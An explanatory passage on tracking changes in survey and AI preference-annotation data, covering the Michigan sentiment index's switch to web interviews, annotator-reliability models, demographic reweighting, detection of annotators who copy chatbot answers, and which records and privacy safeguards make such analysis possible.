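The overall sentiment index had a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods. Highly correlated series rise and fall together but can still differ in level. For example, one component was consistently lower on the web despite a correlation of 0.98, probably because people give more positive answers to a friendly interviewer.

The parallel data became useful in May 2026, when the index fell to 44.8. The previous low was 50.0, in June 2022, but that figure came from phone interviews. Hsu (2026) reports in *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* that the web version stood at 46.3 in June 2022. May 2026 was therefore still a record low, but by 1.5 points rather than 5.2.

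Morning Consult, a rival pollster, cites a higher estimate by the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi, who found that the switch lowered the index by 8.9 points. The two methods differed by only 3.7 points in June 2022, but a single month isn't enough to establish the size of the effect.

One question, about how people expected their income to change, could not be linked at all. The correlation between phone and web answers was just 0.14. The share who expected no change stayed between 22% and 29% by phone but ranged from 18% to 62% on the web. Hsu advises interpreting the trends before and after the switch separately.

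A lab that changes vendors can apply this method by having both vendors label a random sample of the same comparisons for several weeks. It should check each type of prompt separately, because the vendors might differ by a steady amount on coding questions and unpredictably on personal advice. A gradual handover avoids a sudden jump in the labels but does not reduce the total shift. It also makes the shift harder to detect later unless the lab records which vendor produced each label. Michigan publishes individual responses, so outside analysts can separate phone interviews from web ones.

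### Estimating how reliability changes

Anchors measure changes in a whole pool. To follow individual annotators, analysts often start from a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining doctors' conflicting judgments about patients. The analyst first guesses the correct answers, for example by majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error. The analyst then uses these error rates to weight each annotator's answers in a better guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

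The method assumes that every item has a correct answer, that annotators make errors independently of one another, and that each annotator's error rates stay constant. The last assumption fails for some of the image labellers that Mou and colleagues studied. One worker, who passed eight of the ten attention checks, improved over the first few pictures, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. A single error rate would hide these changes.

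Bonald and Combes (2018), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, estimate error rates from how often annotators agree with their peers. Suppose there are two possible answers and an annotator's peers are each wrong 20% of the time. If her own error rate is p, she will agree with a peer with probability

0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

An annotator who is wrong 10% of the time will agree 74% of the time with peers who are wrong 20% of the time. If her agreement falls to 56%, her implied error rate has risen to 40%. The best weight for her vote is ln(1/p − 1), where p is her error rate. This weight is 2.20 at an error rate of 10% and 0.41 at 40%, so one annotator with a 10% error rate should outvote five with a 40% error rate.

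The basic version of this algorithm averages agreement over all past tasks, so it reacts slowly to a recent decline. Bonald and Combes also propose a version for error rates that change over time. A simple approach is to use only each annotator's last 100 comparisons. With one peer per comparison, the standard error on agreement is then four or five points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 74% to 56% but not one from 74% to 70%. A longer window would give a more precise estimate but react more slowly.

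These methods suit image labels better than preferences, because an annotator who sincerely prefers short answers will look unreliable in a pool that prefers long ones. A change that affects everyone may also go unnoticed, since agreement can hold steady or even rise as the labels get worse. If newcomers gradually replace a pool, the estimated "correct" answers will shift towards the newcomers' preferences. Time-varying models are therefore most useful for finding individuals whose work has changed, and anchors are still needed to link one pool to the next.

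### Reweighting to a fixed population

If only the mix of people has changed, a project can give each group the same share of the result in every wave. The reweighted win rate is

p̂ = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

where p₁ is the win rate among labels from group 1, and W₁ is that group's share of the population the project wants to represent.

Suppose women provide 91% of a wave of 1,000 labels, as in the most lopsided Prolific sample after the TikTok video. If women choose the longer response 55% of the time and men 45%, the longer response wins 54.1% of the time. Reweighting men and women to equal shares lowers that to 50%. But each label from a man then counts about ten times as much as one from a woman, so the 1,000 labels provide about as much precision as 330 equally weighted ones.

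Reweighting assumes that researchers know which groups matter and that the annotators who remain from each group judge as its other members would. It can't restore a group that has left the pool completely. It also doesn't correct for tired annotators or copied labels unless those problems are correlated with group membership.

The traits used for weighting need to be reasonably stable, too. When the Michigan survey reinterviewed people, about one in five reported a different political affiliation than before. Starting in March 2025, the share of Republicans in the sample fell below its usual range, but national polls by Gallup also showed a shift away from the party that year. Weighting every month to the 2024 party shares would have treated a probable change in public opinion as a fault in the sample.

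Hsu instead checked where respondents lived, since counties' voting patterns change slowly. In the phone sample, the share of people from consistently Democratic counties exceeded the share from consistently Republican ones by an average of 22 points, compared with 8 to 10 points in the population. In the web sample, the gap was under 10 points. The new method therefore reached a more representative mix of places, but it made the index harder to compare with earlier years. An annotation project could likewise weight by country or profession more safely than by opinions that may change.

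### Finding copied labels without a correct answer

None of these methods is designed to detect annotators who copy a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues, who simulated such cheating on MultiPref, score annotators by how much they agree with their peers beyond what an AI's answers can explain. The project first asks a model to label the comparisons itself and groups them by the model's answer, Z. When there are two possible labels and annotators tend to agree, an annotator's expected score is

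S = Σₖ P(Z = k) × [M_same(k) − M_diff(k)]

M_same(k) is the chance that the annotator and a peer give matching labels on the same comparison when the AI's label is k. M_diff(k) is the chance that their labels match on two different comparisons that both have the AI label k. Subtracting M_diff(k) from M_same(k) removes agreement that comes only from both tending to favour the same label.

Suppose the AI chose response A in 100 comparisons. Two honest annotators both chose A on 60 of these, both chose B on 20, and disagreed on the other 20, and each chose A 70 times in total. Their labels match on 80% of the comparisons. If we pair one annotator's label on one comparison with the other's label on a different comparison, the labels match 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The difference is 0.22. If the pattern were mirrored in comparisons where the AI chose B, their overall score would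 also be 0.22.

An annotator who copies the AI always chooses A in this group. The honest peer matches the copier 70% of the time, whether on the same comparison or different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers always match each other, whether on the same comparison or different ones, so they also score zero, though their score would be perfect by ordinary agreement.

The score can also warn of problems across a whole pool. If one annotator copies half of her labels while her peers stay honest, her score falls by half, to 0.11. If everyone independently copies half, the average score falls by three quarters, to 0.055. Harder comparisons or more random clicking could lower the score as much, so a project would need to compute it on anchors or similar comparisons in each wave.

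The table shows how often an honest annotator outscored a simulated cheater in the researchers' tests, where 50% is chance.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Agreement beyond chance | The same, grouped by AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (MultiPref) | 65% | 68% | 70% | 85% |
| Hateful comments | 66% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
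| Toxic comments | 60% | 85% | 89% | 91% |

Grouping by AI label helped most with preferences and only slightly with the other tasks. In most tests, AI labels for half of the questions were enough to beat the version that ignored AI answers.

The method works less well if annotators copy a model other than the one the project used. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several likely models and keeping each annotator's lowest score. When copiers are rare or use many different models, they don't resemble one another much, and older methods such as Dawid and Skene's can work as well or better.

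Two other limits matter more for current projects. The tests used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, and newer chatbots may share more of the patterns that distinguish human answers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method could reward the wrong agreement if AI becomes much better than people at the task. In the original tests, some annotators whose labels counted as honest scored below the cheaters' average, perhaps because they had received harder comparisons. A low score therefore justifies reviewing someone's work but doesn't prove that they copied.

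### Records that make these methods possible

Every method here depends on information that a file of chosen and rejected responses does not contain.

| Record | What it allows a project to do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent random code for each annotator | Separate newcomers from people whose habits changed | Links all of one person's choices |
| Date and position in the session | Compare waves and look for fatigue | Exact times reveal people's working hours |
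| Platform, vendor and entry requirements | Find sudden changes of pool | Commercial secrecy |
| Version of the instructions | Separate new rules from new annotators | Commercial secrecy |
| AI policy and any AI output shown | Separate assisted labels from unaided ones | Cannot reveal secret use |
| Every label before merging | Measure disagreement and detect copying | Requires several labels per comparison |

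Annotator codes are especially useful when combined with anchors. Suppose support for the old model on the anchors falls from 70% to 62% in the second wave, with half of that wave's labels from returning annotators and half from newcomers. If support fell from 70% to 68% among returning annotators and is 56% among newcomers, most of the fall comes from turnover. If it is 62% in both groups, something has changed for everyone, such as the instructions, public taste or the use of AI. Without codes, both cases would appear as the same eight-point fall.

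People can still be identified after their names are replaced with codes. In a pool of 40 experts, an annotator's country, age and medical specialty may be enough to identify them, which would link hundreds of their choices about politics or health to a known person. A project can reduce this risk by storing the list that links names to codes separately, publishing only broad categories, and giving detailed records to approved researchers. Yeates and colleagues took a similar approach to access in the 2023 exam study. Their ethics approval limited public release of the data, but researchers can get the data on reasonable request.

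Publishing less precise dates also protects annotators, with little loss of useful information. The week of each label is enough to compare most waves, and the label's position in the session preserves the evidence of fatigue. Giving annotators new codes in every wave would protect them more, but nobody could then tell returning annotators from newcomers.

Extra labels cost far more than storing a few extra fields, because people must be paid to read two long responses. Adding a second label to every comparison nearly doubles the cost of annotation, while adding one to a random tenth raises it by about 10%. In the 2023 exam study, video scores made up 11% of the data, and the linking took about 40 minutes per examiner and 12 hours of a technician's time. A project with a small budget can keep all the records in the table, merge none of them, and spend the remaining money on anchors, which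 only the current pool can label for the first time.
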